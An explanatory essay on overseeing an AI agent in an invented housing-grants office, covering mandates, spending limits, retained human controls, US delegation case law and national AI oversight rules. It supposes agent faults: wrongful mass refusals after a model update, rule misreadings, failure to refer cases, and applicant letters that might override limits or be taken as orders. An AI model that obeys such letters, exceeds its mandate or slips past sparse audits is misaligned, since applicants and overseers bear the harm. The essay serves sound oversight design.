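In this design, a machine-learning component can make the result stricter but can never turn a denial into permission. This rule is useful even to an office that does not adopt the rest of the architecture, because it prevents a persuasive claim letter from causing the system to override a limit.

The architecture is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it as future work. They cite a test by researchers at Flinders University in Australia of a simpler set of fixed controls outside the model. The test covered about 12,600 responses, and the controls improved all four models. But those models were only giving advice, and the researchers did not recommend the controls for agents that act.

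### Limits that need judgement

Governments have already turned some laws into computer code. Blycha and colleagues report that most of this work covers prescriptive rules, such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits. Rules with complicated exceptions can also be coded, as researchers showed in 1986 when they expressed the British Nationality Act as a computer program. Provisions that call for judgement are harder to code.

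A program can easily check whether a payment exceeds $2,000, a home is in the city, or a mandate has expired. It cannot check in the same way whether a builder's price is "reasonable", because that depends on the condition of the house, the difficulty of the work and what other builders would charge. An AI model can give an opinion on the price, perhaps a good one, but that opinion is a judgement that could be wrong, so it cannot replace a fixed limit on the agent.

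Blycha and colleagues suggest keeping the original legal wording and adding code only for conduct that the system must require or prevent. The office could therefore keep "reasonable" as the rule and have the system send any price more than 25 per cent above the city's average for that repair to an officer, who would decide whether it was justified. Replacing "reasonable" with a fixed 25 per cent limit would reject fair prices for unusually difficult roofs, and builders might start charging just under the limit.

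### The housing agent's mandate

The invented housing office could combine these ideas in a ten-line mandate:

| Subject | Text of the mandate | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Grants pay for urgent repairs that make homes in the city safe to live in. They cover no more than the reasonable cost of the repair. | Officers' judgement |
| Meaning of "urgent" | A repair is urgent if it keeps water out of a room the household uses, restores heating, or removes a danger that an inspector has certified. | Officers' judgement |
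| Permitted acts | The agent may read claim files, write to applicants, pay grants, refuse claims and demand repayment. It may do nothing else. | Credentials |
| Limit per claim | The agent may pay up to $2,000 immediately. It may pay up to $10,000 after the check for larger payments, and never more. | Payment system |
| Refusals and repayments | These take effect only after the check for adverse decisions. The agent must give the applicant its reasons. | Claims system |
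| Limits per day | The agent may make up to 400 payments of $2,000 or less, totalling no more than $400,000. It may issue up to 75 refusals and demands for repayment. | Payment and claims systems |
| Cases for an officer | The agent must refer a claim if the applicant contests a decision, the documents conflict, or the price is more than 25 per cent above average. It must also refer a claim it would refuse if the applicant mentions illness, disability or danger. | Claims system for prices and contested decisions; otherwise the agent, with checks by officers |
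| Instructions and other agents | Only the head of grants may instruct the agent. It may use the office's payments agent, within the same limits, but no other agent. | Credentials and testing |
| Records | The agent must log each decision, its reasons and the version of the mandate it applied. | Claims system |
| Expiry and revocation | The mandate ends after 13 weeks, or when the supplier changes the model, unless the head of grants renews it. Any grants officer or the city auditor may stop the agent immediately. | Credentials |

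The purpose states what the money is for and limits each grant to the cost of the repair, much as "sufficient" limited the telecommunications regulator. The definition of "urgent" refers to facts an inspector could confirm. It covers any room the household uses, including a disabled applicant's only usable toilet.

The list of permitted acts is closed, so the agent does not gain powers by implication. Changing an applicant's bank details is not on the list, so the agent's credentials should not allow it, even if the change seems incidental to paying a grant.

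The limit per claim lets the agent pay most grants without delay, while the $10,000 maximum would catch an error such as an extra zero. It restrains the agent but may not protect the office against an applicant who reasonably relied on a larger award. The mandate does not yet specify the checks on larger payments and adverse decisions, because the office still has to choose them. Applicants need reasons for a refusal so they can contest it.

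On an average day the agent makes 320 small payments and issues 60 refusals or demands for repayment. If the small payments average $1,000, they total $320,000 a day. Each daily limit is 25 per cent above the usual level, which leaves room for a busy day. A payment system cannot detect a wrongful refusal, but the claims system can count refusals. An agent that misread a rule could therefore issue only 75 in a day, instead of refusing every pending claim in one morning. However, a storm might bring in enough claims to reach the limits by noon. The head of grants could then raise the limits for the day, after checking that the storm was the cause.

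The referral line describes particular situations because agents are unreliable at deciding when to ask. The agent still has to notice that documents conflict or that an applicant has mentioned an illness, so officers should check some of the claims it did not refer.

The line on instructions follows a rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), under which a delegate must obey lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. The mandate must name those people so that the agent does not treat a demand in an applicant's letter as an order. The payments agent shares the same limits, so using it does not increase the total the agents can spend. The log records the mandate's version so that an auditor can judge each decision by the rules in force at the time.

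After 13 weeks the agent will have made about 26,000 decisions, which gives the head of grants plenty of evidence to decide whether to renew the mandate. Under the *Restatement*, a human delegate's authority also ends when circumstances should make it clear that the principal would no longer agree. The office should not rely on an AI agent to notice this, so the mandate names a change of model as one such event. Revocation of a human delegate's authority takes effect when the delegate has notice of it. The office can cancel an AI agent's credentials directly, so the agent does not need to read or understand a message. Several people can stop the agent, but only one can renew its mandate. This is because an unnecessary stop delays some grants for a few hours, while a faulty agent left running could make hundreds of wrong decisions in a day.

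## Choosing what control to keep

The invented housing office's mandate requires checks on refusals, demands for repayment and larger payments, but the office has yet to choose those checks. It can choose from six forms of retained control, which differ mainly in when a person steps in. That timing determines whether the person can prevent a wrong decision or only repair it.

Prior approval requires a human to agree before an action takes effect. With an objection period, the action takes effect after a set time unless a human blocks it. A power to reverse on request lets the person affected ask a human for a new decision. In a sample audit, humans check a chosen share of actions after they take effect. A complaint alerts the office to a possible mistake but does not entitle anyone to a new decision. A power to revoke lets the office end the agent's authority. The table lists these controls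 from most to least intensive.

| Control | Main cost | What it can prevent | What it can only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Staff time on every case, and a delay for every applicant | Any mistake the approver notices | Mistakes the approver misses |
| Objection period | A delay for every applicant, and staff time on the cases someone examines | Mistakes someone notices in time | Mistakes nobody notices before the period ends |
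| Power to reverse on request | Staff time on each request | Further harm from the contested decision | Harm the applicant has already suffered |
| Sample audit | Staff time on the sample | Repetition of a mistake the sample reveals | Wrong decisions in the sample, and similar ones that staff can trace |
| Complaints | Staff time to read complaints and follow them up | Repetition of a mistake people report | The reported mistake, if the office acts on it |
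| Power to revoke | Staff time to take over the agent's work | All further actions by the agent | Nothing, since past decisions stand until someone reverses them |

When officers fall behind, claims pile up under prior approval, but under an objection period, decisions take effect without anyone having examined them. Prior approval of the 300 weekly refusals and recoveries would take ten officers. One officer could run an objection period for them, but would have time to study only 30 files a week. If 30 of the 300 decisions were wrong and the officer picked files at random, the officer would see about three of the wrong ones, and the other 27 or so would take effect.

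A sample audit is much more likely to find common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose an officer checks 30 of the week's 1,600 small payments at random. If 10 per cent of the payments are wrong, the sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is only 26 per cent. At that lower error rate, the officer would still have a 30 per cent chance of seeing no wrong payments in four weekly audits, although the agent would have made 64, worth up to $128,000.

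Revoking the agent's authority is quick, but it stops the good decisions along with the bad. The office would then have 2,000 claims a week and too few officers to decide them. Managers who expect that backlog may wait too long to revoke the agent's authority, so the power is more useful if the office has a replacement ready, such as an earlier version of the agent.

### The patent judges

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, American judges have had to consider how much control a superior needs. The President must nominate "principal" officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress can let a department head alone appoint "inferior" officers. Officers are inferior if their work is directed and supervised "at some level" by someone the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The cases concern human officials, but they describe arrangements that an office could copy for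 an AI agent.

The officers in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021) were administrative patent judges, who decide whether existing patents are valid. Their superiors could dismiss them only for good cause, and nobody above them in the executive branch could review their decisions. The majority objected that "the buck stops with" these judges, as the law firm Venable (2021) reports.

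Before the Supreme Court's *Arthrex* ruling, the Director of the patent office controlled whether to open a review of a patent and which judges would hear it, as the Harvard Law Review notes in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc*, an essay on a later case. The majority thought this was not enough, because the Director could influence who decided but could not change the decision. The remedy was to let the Director review the judges' decisions and replace them. IPWatchdog's *In Arthrex Ruling, SCOTUS Says Director Review of Decisions* (2021) quotes the limit that Chief Justice Roberts put on this duty: "the Director need not review every decision".

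Four justices thought the existing supervision was sufficient. Justice Breyer thought the patent judges were validly appointed because the Director and the Secretary of Commerce already gave them enough direction, according to JD Supra's summary of his opinion. Justice Thomas would have left the scheme as Congress wrote it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The housing office chooses the model, writes the mandate and decides which claims the agent receives. This kind of control satisfied the dissenters, and they had a point, because these choices affect every claim while reversing a decision affects only one. But these choices cannot help a family whose claim the agent has already refused. To help that family, the office also needs the power to reverse the agent's decisions, as the majority demanded.

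### The health task force

The Supreme Court case *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned authority delegated to the 16 volunteer experts on the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. They grade services such as cancer screening, and since 2010 most health insurers have had to cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. A company that objected to some of this coverage argued that nobody supervised the experts.

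The Court ruled against the company by six votes to three. It held that the Secretary of Health and Human Services supervised the experts through two controls. The Secretary could dismiss them at will, and could review and block a recommendation in the year or more before it binds insurers. The controls reinforced each other because the Secretary could ask the task force to reconsider a recommendation, dismiss any members who refused, and put the question to their replacements before the year was over.

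The Court said that the Secretary could also tighten the arrangement without new legislation, by issuing a regulation under which no recommendation took effect until he or someone he chose had approved it. A separate committee that recommends vaccines already worked under a similar rule. An office can build the same option into an AI agent's mandate by starting with an objection period and letting a named official switch to prior approval when something looks wrong.

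The company also complained that the Secretary could block an A or B grade but could not order the task force to award one. The Court saw less danger in that, because insurers remain free to cover a service or not when it lacks a high grade. The housing office cannot rely on this reasoning. If an officer blocks a wrongful refusal, the family still has no grant, so the officer also needs the power to award one.

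Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, replied that Congress had made the task force independent of the Secretary. In his reading, the one-year interval let the Secretary decide when insurers had to comply but not what the task force recommended. He pointed out that the department had not claimed to supervise the task force between 2010 and the start of the lawsuit. The agency that supports the task force had stated on its website that the experts' work didn't need the department's approval.

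The majority may have read the statutes correctly, but Thomas's history shows a practical weakness in the design. A Secretary who does not believe he can block a recommendation will not examine it to decide whether he should. The mandate for an AI agent should therefore name the people who can block its decisions, and the office should have them practise doing so.

It remains unclear how the two controls combine. The Harvard Law Review essay describes two possibilities: either control is enough alone, or more of one makes up for less of the other. Full power to reverse decisions was enough in *Arthrex*, even though the judges had job protection. No ruling settles whether power to dismiss would be enough without any power to reverse. The essay tentatively suggests that the current Court would prefer to treat either control as enough.

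A scale is more useful for designing controls because the power to reverse a decision can be partial. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), which concerned Coast Guard judges, the reviewing court could not reconsider the facts if "some competent evidence" supported the judges' finding. A housing officer with similarly limited power could correct an agent's misreading of the mandate but might have to accept its misreading of an inspector's report.

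### The telephone fund's administrator

The delegate in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* was a private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company. It projects the federal telephone subsidy fund's quarterly spending and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts. The FCC, the telecommunications regulator, reviews these projections, revises them if necessary, and uses them to set the rate that carriers pay. It has 14 days after publishing the rate to make changes, and then the rate is "deemed approved".

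The challengers argued that this let the company's figures become law if the FCC did not respond. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began, so the deadline only ended the FCC's last chance to change the rate. The ruling therefore only weakly supports an objection period in which nobody has looked at the decision.

The challengers also argued that the FCC approved the figures too automatically. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had agreed by nine votes to seven, describing the charge as "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp", according to Communications Daily's *5th Circuit Sides With Consumers' Research in USF Contributions Challenge* (2024). The Supreme Court thought the number of revisions did not matter. It was enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's consent, "regardless of how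 freely given".

The Court relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) for this. In *Carter Coal*, it had struck down a law that let large coal producers set terms for their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court called that arrangement "unquestionably valid" without asking how often the agency had rejected the boards' proposals.

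The Court also explained why a low number of revisions might be harmless. Former FCC commissioners said that the company shares its projections informally beforehand, so the two sides may settle their disagreements before anything becomes public. The company's task is also narrow. It may not make policy, it must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and anyone it treats wrongly can ask the FCC to decide the matter from scratch. These limits reassure an outsider more than the power to revise does alone.

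Justice Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have struck down the whole scheme because it gave the FCC the power to tax, so he did not decide this question. But he noted that the company's directors overwhelmingly represent organisations with a financial stake in a larger fund. A superior who seldom changes the figures is more worrying when the people producing them gain from high ones. In a March 2026 brief, after the ruling, the FCC (2026) was still defending its choice of the company and the appointment of the company's directors.

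### Whether unused powers work on machines

In all three cases, the majority asked whether a superior could control the outcome, and did not require anyone to review every decision. This rule is workable for judges because statutes and regulations show them who holds a power, while they cannot easily measure how closely officials review decisions. It also works reasonably well for human delegates, because a power can influence them even when nobody uses it.

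In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court attributed this influence to an officer's "presumed desire to avoid removal", which creates "here-and-now subservience". An expert who knows that the Secretary can dismiss her will consider his views even on recommendations he never reads. Similarly, a clerk who expects a supervisor to check one file in fifty has a reason to be careful with all fifty.

An AI agent may have no desire to keep its position, in which case threatening to remove it has no effect unless someone does remove it. The threat still influences the supplier, which wants to keep its contract, but the supplier can correct only the faults that it or the office has found.

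Replacement is faster with machines than with people. A Secretary who dismisses members of the task force has to find new experts and wait for them to study the evidence. The housing office could run a week's pending refusals through a different model in an afternoon and send every disagreement to an officer. This would miss any mistake that both models made, so the office would still need people to audit its decisions.

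The power to review is harder to transfer, because it depends on how many decisions there are. The task force has given high grades to a little over 40 services, and the Secretary has at least a year to consider each new one. The FCC sets one rate a quarter. An AI agent that took 2,000 actions an hour would take 80,000 in a 40-hour week, and an officer who had time to study 30 of them would see about one in 2,700. The officer could legally reverse any of the actions but would have almost no effect on the results.

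An office therefore needs a stricter test for an AI agent than the Supreme Court applied to officials. Somebody must be likely to learn of a bad decision while there is still time to stop it. Officers could read more files, but they could also watch the daily totals. If the housing agent's refusals of claims for leaking roofs doubled after a model update, the totals would show it. An officer should then be able to block every refusal since the update with a single instruction. A week's objection period would protect applicants much better if officers had both tools than if they had to find and block each refusal separately.

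### Inspections and complaints

Overseers can look for mistakes themselves or wait for someone to report them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called the first approach "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they object.

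McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred to supervise agencies through "fire alarms", or complaints from the people affected, rather than through inspections. They were answering critics who thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise. Inspections can take up legislators' time with matters that trouble nobody, and checking only a sample can miss the decisions that hurt voters most. With complaints, the people affected do much of the work of finding violations, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

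This is a good argument for letting people complain about an AI agent. An applicant knows things about the house that are not in the file, and she has a strong reason to complain if the agent ignores them. Complaints also increase as the agent makes more mistakes, while the number of files an officer can inspect stays the same.

But complaints reveal only harm that somebody notices. A household that wrongly receives a grant is unlikely to report the error, and the loss is spread across all the city's taxpayers. A family that has never seen the definition of "urgent" may not realise that a refusal was wrong. A single applicant cannot tell that the agent treats one group worse than another without comparing many claims. If the agent favoured well-written letters, the people it treated unfairly would also be among those least able to write a persuasive complaint.

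A complaint also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it, and Australia's government kept Robodebt going for years after heavy public criticism.

Suppose again that 30 of the housing agent's 300 weekly refusals and recoveries are wrong, and that one in five of the affected families complains. The office would hear about six of the mistakes, but could not tell from those complaints alone whether the agent had made six that week or sixty. An officer who audited 30 of the 300 decisions at random would find only about three mistakes, but could infer that roughly one decision in ten was wrong. The office therefore needs complaints to find particular families who need help, and audits to estimate how many others there are.

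### Promising not to interfere

A superior can also have too much control. Nou's *Subdelegating Powers* studies why the heads of American agencies often promise not to second-guess their subordinates. She distinguishes a reviewable subdelegation, in which the agency head can still reject the subordinate's decision, from a final one, in which the subordinate's decision is the agency's.

Like Aghion and Tirole, Nou argues that subordinates put less effort into gathering information when they expect the boss to overrule them. Review also takes up the boss's time and resources. But the subordinate's aims may differ from the boss's. Nou therefore predicts that agency heads will give up review when they broadly share their subordinates' aims or when checking their work would take too much time and resources, and will keep a veto when their aims are far apart.

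Her best example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. Under Christopher Cox, its chairman until 2009, enforcement staff had to travel to Washington to present their cases before they could issue subpoenas, which force companies to hand over documents. Cox often postponed decisions at the last minute, and many staff stopped putting effort into new cases. His successor, Mary Schapiro, handed the power to the director of enforcement, who passed it on to senior staff. The number of formal investigation orders nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012.

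Some of that increase may have had other causes. Schapiro wanted more enforcement than Cox did, and the financial crisis had given investigators plenty to look into. The number of orders also doesn't measure the quality of the investigations. But the staff's accounts of becoming discouraged under Cox support Nou's explanation.

Since an AI agent doesn't need such encouragement, the office gives up little by keeping the power to overrule it. The effort of review still matters, and so does whether the agent and the office share aims. Cox knew that his lawyers favoured tougher enforcement and could allow for that when they described a case. The housing office cannot know which way its agent's decisions lean until it has audited many of them, so it has a reason to keep the power of review at least until then.

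In another of Nou's examples, the superior wanted to look impartial. In 2000 the Secretary of Commerce proposed to give the director of the Census Bureau the final decision on whether to adjust the census with statistical sampling, a method that Republicans had sued to block. The department explained that review by the Secretary could make the decision appear to rest on something other than statistics. The same concern applies when a manager can reverse any of an AI agent's decisions, because the manager can also do so for a friend, or for a city councillor who calls about a constituent's roof. The office can reduce this risk by requiring written reasons for each reversal and including reversals in its audits.

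The argument about effort does apply to the officers who check the agent. If the head of grants regularly overturned their objections to keep claims moving, they would have little reason to study the next file closely. The SEC's managers had experience of this problem. The office could prevent it by making an officer's objection final for that claim. The head of grants could then retrain an officer who repeatedly made bad objections, but could not let the agent's refusal through.

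## Matching the control to the level of authority

The housing office has six kinds of control to choose from and cannot afford the most expensive one for every decision. Several governments have published rules for matching human oversight to an AI system. Canada's rules score the whole system, the European Union's depend mainly on what people use it for, and British data protection law's depend on the kind of data it processes. None of these rules includes a way to weigh the benefit of a human review against its cost, so the office also needs one.

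### Canada's requirements by level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, has the most detailed scale. A department scores its system with the government's questionnaire, and the resulting level determines the department's duties. At Levels I and II, the system may decide cases without direct human involvement. Blycha and colleagues report that at Levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

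The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable and to improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line (Etemad, 2026, in *SCITUS*). The table below follows a draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the wording in force may differ in detail.

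| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone. People check its quality and can override it. | As Level I | People review the system's output, and a person makes the final decision. | As Level III |
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | As Level I | Adds the technical side, and staff must repeat it | As Level III |
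| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | As Level I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Reasons for a refusal | A general explanation on a public website | Adds an explanation to the person refused | As Level II | As Level II |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no senior approval at Levels I and II. It also let a department skip the expert review if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The draft removes that option and requires a senior official to approve every system. Without this requirement, a department could have used a low-scoring system that no particular person had agreed to.

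The scale's main weakness is the jump between Levels II and III. In the earlier example, one more point for safeguards moved the housing agent from Level III to Level II. The office would need its 67 officers to make the final decision on every claim at Level III, but on none at Level II. No plausible difference in risk between those two scores could justify such a large difference in staffing.

The jump is so large because one level covers both the agent's refusals and its small payments. Departments can do more than their level requires, and at least one does. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes a system that sorts Canadian visa applications. The government rated the system Level II, but officers still make every refusal. The immigration department therefore matched the control to the kind of decision and not only to the system's level.

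Canada's draft also leaves open what the person at Levels III and IV must do. It calls for "clearly defined human involvement" and a review for "accuracy and appropriateness", but does not specify how long the review should take or which documents the reviewer should see, so an officer who signs 100 refusals an hour could arguably comply.

However, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive even to systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive just by having an officer sign, because the directive covers real authority as well as formal authority.

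The same guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear statutory criteria without replacing anyone's judgement, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18. Because income averaging is a simple calculation, a Canadian department running a scheme like Robodebt could argue that the directive did not apply. But the better argument would be that raising a debt from averaged income replaces an officer's judgement about whether the person owes the money.

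A department must reassess a system after upgrading its analytical capabilities, but not after retraining a model in a way that makes no significant difference. When a supplier updates the model behind an AI agent, the department has to test the agent to find out whether the update requires a reassessment.

### Rules that depend on the action

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, bases oversight on each action an agent takes. It recommends human review or confirmation whenever an action changes something in a system, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record. Departments may skip this step only if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible".

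The guide also describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times, and at the next it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it sends the invitation itself and reports back. At the highest, it also reschedules the meeting when people's availability changes. However, the guide's test for requiring confirmation depends on the action rather than the level of autonomy. This is more useful because a rescheduled meeting, for example, is usually easy to put right however autonomous the agent is.

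The test is difficult to apply to the housing agent's small payments. A $300 mistake may have a low impact on the city, but recovering the money from a household that has already spent it is not trivial. Since the exception requires both conditions, officers would have to confirm all 1,600 small payments a week. The Canadian government tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it, and how to deal with tired reviewers, but it gives no formula for deciding which confirmations to drop when there are too few staff.

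Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a similar approach in January 2026 in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to consider what data and systems an agent can reach and whether its actions are reversible. They should then set checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before a high-stakes or irreversible action. The framework gives more weight to reversibility than most autonomy scales do, but each organisation decides what counts as high-stakes.

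Six national cybersecurity agencies went further in guidance they published on 1 May 2026. They recommend using AI agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, with human approval checkpoints, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. Under this advice, the housing office could not let its agent refuse claims, even if an officer approved each refusal. The agencies were mainly concerned with security, which may explain why they preferred to limit the tasks instead of adding reviewers as the stakes rise.

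### European and British law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article does not rank these three factors, so the people who build and use a system have to decide what each combination calls for.

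These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Etemad reports that a June amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027. The Act's transparency obligations kept their August 2026 date.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's data protection rule on solely automated decisions, which is usually read as requiring a person to take part in making the decision. An organisation could satisfy one rule and break the other. For example, an officer with a working stop button might oversee the housing agent well enough for Article 14, while the agent's refusals would still be solely automated under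 data protection law.

The Act also has no separate category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside its own system, and whose rights those actions affect. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk. A customer service agent that pays refunds usually has lighter transparency duties, unless it feeds into decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. A retailer could therefore give an agent a large refund budget without triggering Article 14, because the high-risk category depends more on the field than on how much power the agent has.

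As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a working draft. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. Adding reviewers would not be enough, because the organisation could not show what they were supposed to review.

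The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, adds that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while lower-risk processing may justify "lighter approaches". This supports scaling oversight with risk but doesn't quantify how much each level needs. Earlier EDPS guidance (2025) is more useful. It identifies the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention, and defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a review that never changes a wrong decision is not meaningful oversight, even if the law requires it.

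Britain has moved away from requiring human involvement in advance. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the country's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions by default. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The default does not cover decisions based on special categories of personal data, such as health records.

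A scale based on the type of data can produce odd results. If two families had the same leak and the same refusal, the stricter rule might apply only to the one whose letter mentioned a child's asthma. Here the distinction protects a more vulnerable household, but an equally sick child whose parents did not mention the illness would get less protection. The boundary of the British rule is also ambiguous, because a decision with "meaningful human involvement" does not count as solely automated. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* worry that this encourages organisations to add a token human.

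### When a review is worth its cost

None of these rules tells the housing office whether to spend its next hour of staff time on refusals or on payments. A simple cost-benefit rule can. The office should review a class of action before it takes effect when

**error rate × loss per error × catch rate > cost of one review**

The product of the first two terms is the average loss from an unreviewed decision. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects, so multiplying the average loss by it gives the average loss that a review prevents.

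Suppose a review in the invented housing office costs $10 and the catch rate is 60 per cent. The office would have to estimate the other figures by examining past decisions.

| Class of action | Number a week | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and recoveries | 300 | 4% | $2,000 | $48.00 |
| Payments above $2,000 | 100 | 2% | $3,000 | $36.00 |
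| Smaller payments | 1,600 | 1% | $300 | $1.80 |

The office should therefore require prior approval for refusals, recoveries and larger payments, which would specify the checks that the agent's mandate left open. Reviewing every small payment would be wasteful because each review would cost $10 and even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $3 of loss per payment.

Reviewing all 2,000 decisions would cost $20,000 a week and prevent $20,880 of loss, a gain of $880. If the catch rate were 57 per cent instead of 60, the office would lose money. Reviewing the 400 most serious decisions and sampling 5 per cent of the small payments, or 80 a week, would cost $4,800 and prevent $18,000 of loss, a gain of $13,200.

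That calculation doesn't count the sample as preventing any losses, because officers check those payments after the money has gone. The office would gain $14,000 a week if it dropped the sample. The extra $800 pays for checking whether the 1 per cent error rate is still correct. Without that check, the office would have no good reason to keep trusting the figure it uses to exempt small payments from review.

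That information takes time to collect. At a 1 per cent error rate, 13 weeks of samples would contain about ten wrong payments, of which officers would notice about six. To estimate the true rate, the office would have to allow for the errors officers missed. Canada's draft amendments would help, because they would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrides the system.

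Reviewing refusals would pay for itself as long as officers caught at least 12.5 per cent of the mistakes, or about 17 per cent for larger payments. The decision to review them therefore does not depend on knowing the exact catch rate.

A $10 review is also quicker. If an officer's time costs $40 an hour, it takes 15 minutes, while the full study that limited each officer to 30 files a week takes 80 minutes and costs about $53. Even if a full study of a refusal caught every mistake, it would prevent $80 of loss, for a net gain of about $27, compared with $38 for the quick review. Three officers could do all 480 quick reviews. The comparison depends on whether a quick review catches 60 per cent of mistakes, which has to be measured by studying how people review a machine's work.

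The rule should also account for mistakes that reviewers introduce. Of the 300 weekly refusals and recoveries, 288 are correct. If officers wrongly overturned 2 per cent of these, at a cost of $2,000 each, the average benefit of a review would fall from $48 to $9.60, slightly less than the review costs. The office should therefore audit some of the officers' reversals as well as the agent's decisions.

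Reviews also delay payments, and applicants bear most of the harm. Each review of a larger payment saves $26 after staff time. If the delay cost families more than that on average, the reviews would do more harm than good. The office could start these reviews the same day, or move families with urgent leaks to the front of the queue.

### What the rule leaves out

The answer depends on whose losses the office counts. A wrongful refusal saves the city money, so an office that counted only its own losses would never review one. The $2,000 in the table is the loss to the family, including the damage from another few weeks of rain. An official filling in the figures has an incentive to underestimate this loss, because a low estimate reduces both the workload and the grant budget. Somebody outside the office, such as the city auditor, should check the estimate.

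Irreversible harm is hard to include in an average. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 1,000 led to the death of someone with lung disease, and the office valued preventing a death at $10 million. That risk alone would add $10,000 to the average loss, five times the amount in the table. With 12 wrongful refusals a week, such a death would occur about once every year and a half on average, so the office could easily conclude from its first year of records that the risk did not exist.

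For this kind of harm, the office should require advance approval without waiting for the calculation to justify it. Canada's guide on agents and Singapore's framework are useful because both treat reversibility as a separate question. The housing agent's small payments are also hard to reverse, but their harm is only financial and the mandate caps it. Irreversibility should count for much more when the harm could be severe.

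The rule also doesn't account for rights. Suppose the agent refused $50 top-ups to existing grants, and 10 per cent of those refusals were wrong. A review would prevent only $3 of loss, so it would not be justified under the rule. But the applicant may still be entitled to reasons, and to a person who can reconsider the decision. The office should first meet every legal duty and every reservation in its own mandate, then use the rule to decide where to add reviews.

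This order of priority has a cost. If the law required officers to approve all 1,600 small payments, the office would spend $16,000 a week to prevent $2,880 of loss. The office would have to comply, but it could reasonably ask legislators to change the law, since the money might do more good if spent on repairs.

Finally, an average can hide a group that the agent treats badly. Suppose that 10 of the 16 wrong small payments a week come from the 100 claims with handwritten estimates, which the agent often misreads. The error rate for those claims is 10 per cent, so a review prevents $18 of loss and is worth its $10 cost. The rate for the other 1,500 claims is only 0.4 per cent. The office would miss this difference if it treated small payments as one class, so it should look for patterns in the mistakes it finds and divide the classes accordingly. It should also compare error rates for different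 groups of applicants, even where a review would not pay for itself, because a fair programme should not make most of its mistakes on one group.

### When one fault affects every payment

The rule works best when mistakes are unrelated, as they often are when different clerks handle different files. But an AI agent can make the same mistake in every file. A 1 per cent error rate could mean 16 scattered mistakes every week, costing $4,800. It could also mean 99 weeks without a mistake and one week in which a faulty update makes all 1,600 small payments wrong, costing $480,000. The average weekly loss is the same, so the rule gives $1.80 per review in both cases.

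During the bad week, the error rate is 100 per cent and each review would prevent $180 of loss. Under the rule, the office should then review every payment, but it doesn't know in advance which week will be bad. Reviewing all 1,600 payments every week would cost $1.6 million over 100 weeks, more than three times the loss from the fault.

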